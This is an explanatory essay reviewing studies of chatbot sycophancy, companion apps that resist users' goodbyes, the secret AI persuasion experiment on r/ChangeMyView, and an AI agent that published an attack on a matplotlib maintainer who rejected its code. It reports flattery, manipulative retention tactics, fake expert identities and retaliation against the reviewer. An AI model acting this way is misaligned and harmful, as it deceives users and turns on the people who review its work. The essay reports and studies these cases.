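
### What flattery does to people

Researchers call excessive agreement and flattery by AI systems *sycophancy*. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum members had judged every poster to be at fault, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

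Cheng and colleagues then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either affirmed their actions or did not. On seven-point scales, people whose actions it affirmed rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more. Lee (2026) reports in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* that the version *Science* published in March 2026 had 2,405 participants.

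The flattering replies in these experiments mentioned the other person in the conflict less often. A chatbot can take Tom's side against Omar without representing what Omar knows, what he wants or which promise Tom broke.

People can feel increasingly understood by a system that retains nothing about them between conversations. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 people to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot, for three weeks. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day. The flattering chatbot made people feel more understood than the neutral one did from the start, and the feeling grew faster, even though the researchers erased its memory after every conversation. People in the flattering group were also slightly less satisfied with their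 real social lives than those in the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), but they spent no less time with others.

In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people tried all three styles and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering chatbot. They tended to say it understood them best or was the easiest to talk to.

Ordinary chatbots may already behave much like flattering ones. *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026) describes an experiment by Hall and Hart in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot that agreed with them, one that challenged them, or a popular one without special instructions. People liked the agreeable chatbot more but felt they had learned more from the challenging one, and the popular chatbot had much the same effects as the agreeable one. Lee cites OpenAI's May 2025 analysis of GPT-4o as evidence that rewarding answers people like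 leads to flattery.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the best evidence against the alarm about flattery. In the study, 1,500 people each faced ten decisions from a set of 30 that included investing money, sharing it with a stranger and forecasting the stock market. They first indicated which way they were leaning, then some consulted a chatbot. The chatbot raised 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Its advice still brought the decisions of people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, although 82% of 249 researchers surveyed predicted that it would push them further apart. The advice also made answers to factual tasks somewhat more accurate.

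Conlon and Schwardmann think people discount the flattery and use the information that comes with it. A chatbot instructed to flatter more had less of this effect, and people found it less useful and less enjoyable. This fits Naveed and Fain's finding that heavier flattery earned no better ratings than the ordinary version. People seem to prefer some agreement to none, but not an unlimited amount.

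The harmful and harmless results also come from different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering chatbot with one that didn't flatter, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann compared chatbot advice with no advice. Flattering advice can be worse than honest advice and still better than none. People also badly want to have been right in a quarrel with a friend, unlike in a stock-market forecast, and this may make flattery harder to discount.

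### Companions that resist a goodbye

Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend or romantic partner, and many of them earn more the longer people stay. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how six of these apps respond when a user tries to leave. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, then the researchers sent a goodbye and recorded the reply, 200 times per app. Across five of the apps, an average of 37% of replies were manipulative, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish that is run by a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies.

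To test whether such replies work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people chat with an AI companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person received one of six replies and could leave or keep chatting.

| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Further messages from the user | Further time |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly goodbye | 0.23 | 16 seconds |
| Hints that she has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 seconds |
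| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 seconds |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 seconds |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 seconds |
| Claims to exist only for the user | 0.93 | 42 seconds |

The manipulative replies kept people talking by provoking curiosity and anger, and the researchers found no sign that people stayed because they enjoyed it. In a sample of the continued conversations, about three quarters of the users repeated that they wanted to leave, and many were polite about it. Some of the effect may just be ordinary manners, since a hint at unfinished business invites a reply, unlike a friendly goodbye.

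The software needs almost no understanding to use these tactics. Jessie's replies to the goodbye were fixed sentences. De Freitas and colleagues found goodbyes in real conversations with a list of 60 phrases such as "gtg" and "ttyl", and a companion app could detect them the same way. The tactics rely on the user's social habits, such as not walking out on someone who is still talking.

It is harder to tell why the commercial apps behave this way. The companies may have trained or instructed their chatbots to hold on to users, or the chatbots may be imitating clingy characters from fiction. On Character.ai, users write many of the characters. But the companies are clearly responsible for the interface around the conversation. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) found many *dark patterns* (designs that steer people against their own interests) and features borrowed from games in the interfaces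 of five popular companion apps. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) uses the term "relationship-based deceptive patterns" for tactics that exploit people's wish to form relationships and could make a company money.

Companion chatbots don't always harm their users. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a trial in which 183 people either chatted with a companion or played word games every day for 21 days. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships, and four weeks later the word games had been more habit-forming. The trial used a supportive chatbot, so the results may not apply to one that pleads with people to stay.

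### People who had not agreed to take part

In two well-documented cases, AI systems tried to influence people who had not agreed to deal with them. The first was on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. In April 2025 the moderators announced that University of Zurich researchers had secretly posted AI-generated comments there. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes the announcement and reports that the university gave the lead researcher a warning. In Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025), a university spokesperson confirmed that the university's authorities knew of the incidents and said the researchers had decided not to publish.

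The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that the bots posted 1,783 comments over about four months and earned 137 "deltas", which forum members award to someone who has changed their view. The researchers chose the forum and ran the accounts. Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* reports that they also used a separate bot to search people's profiles and tailor the replies to them. The people who posted stated their own opinions, so the system had to infer little about what they believed.

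The invented identities required more social knowledge. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, the bots posed as a trauma counsellor and as a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement, among others. Each identity gives its holder special standing to speak on the subject being discussed. If the report is right, the language model matched group membership to authority on a topic, which is part of social structure. But people in online arguments often begin by stating who they are, so the model could have copied the habit. Comparing replies that claim a fitting identity, an unfitting one or none would show whether the match mattered.

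The second case began in February 2026, when Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the charting software matplotlib, rejected code from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. Willison (2026), a programmer who followed the exchange, reported that the agent replied with a link to a blog post attacking Shambaugh as prejudiced. 404 Media's *Ars Technica pulls article with AI fabricated quotes about AI generated article* quotes the post, which accused him of "gatekeeping" and of deciding that AI agents "aren't welcome contributors".

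In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh reproduces a statement from the agent's anonymous operator, who later came forward. The operator had given the agent its accounts, told it to blog frequently and left it to answer comments, but denied ordering or reading the attack. A file describing the agent's personality included an instruction to have strong opinions and the line "Don't stand down". The agent could edit this file, and the operator didn't know when some of the lines had appeared. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was only pretending to be an AI.

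If the operator's account is true, the agent's readiness to fight came from its personality file, while the language model came up with the target and the accusation. The agent singled out the person who could reject its code and took the dispute to an audience whose opinion could hurt him. This suggests some grasp of roles and reputation, although complaints about gatekeepers are common enough online for a model to imitate. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked directly to its post.

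The agent also misread the project. The task was labelled "good first issue", and Shambaugh had set it aside for new programmers to learn from. He had spent longer describing the task than he would have spent writing the code. Someone who understood the label would have known that good code was not enough. A public attack was also a poor way to win over the people who decide what goes into matplotlib. The agent apologised soon afterwards, and the project never used its code.

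### The same knowledge in honest hands

Knowledge of people helps a teacher or a tactful friend as much as it helps a manipulator. A chatbot that tells Tom his email is unfair has to predict how Omar will read it and phrase the criticism so that Tom will accept it, whereas it needs only Tom's side of the story to flatter him. Good advice about a quarrel can therefore be better evidence of social understanding than successful flattery. But the advice has to be specific, because a chatbot could suggest considering the other person's feelings in almost any quarrel.

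The models in Slater and colleagues' experiment, like the people, were better at creating true beliefs than false ones. This means the ability to influence beliefs can be used to inform people at least as well as to deceive them, though it doesn't show that the models preferred honesty. Honest feedback also need not be less useful. In a second experiment by Naveed and Fain, 198 people revised emails with a chatbot's help, and those who had the accurate version of the chatbot improved their writing about as much as the rest.

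Training on approval may teach a chatbot to exploit a trait it previously treated as a reason to take care. Williams and colleagues suggest that their chatbot was slower to target users described as gullible than users who liked red because the word "gullible" at first made it more careful. Researchers could check whether the trained chatbot still uses the original model's internal pattern for gullibility by finding that pattern before the training and suppressing it afterwards. If it does, the chatbot should stop singling out gullible users.
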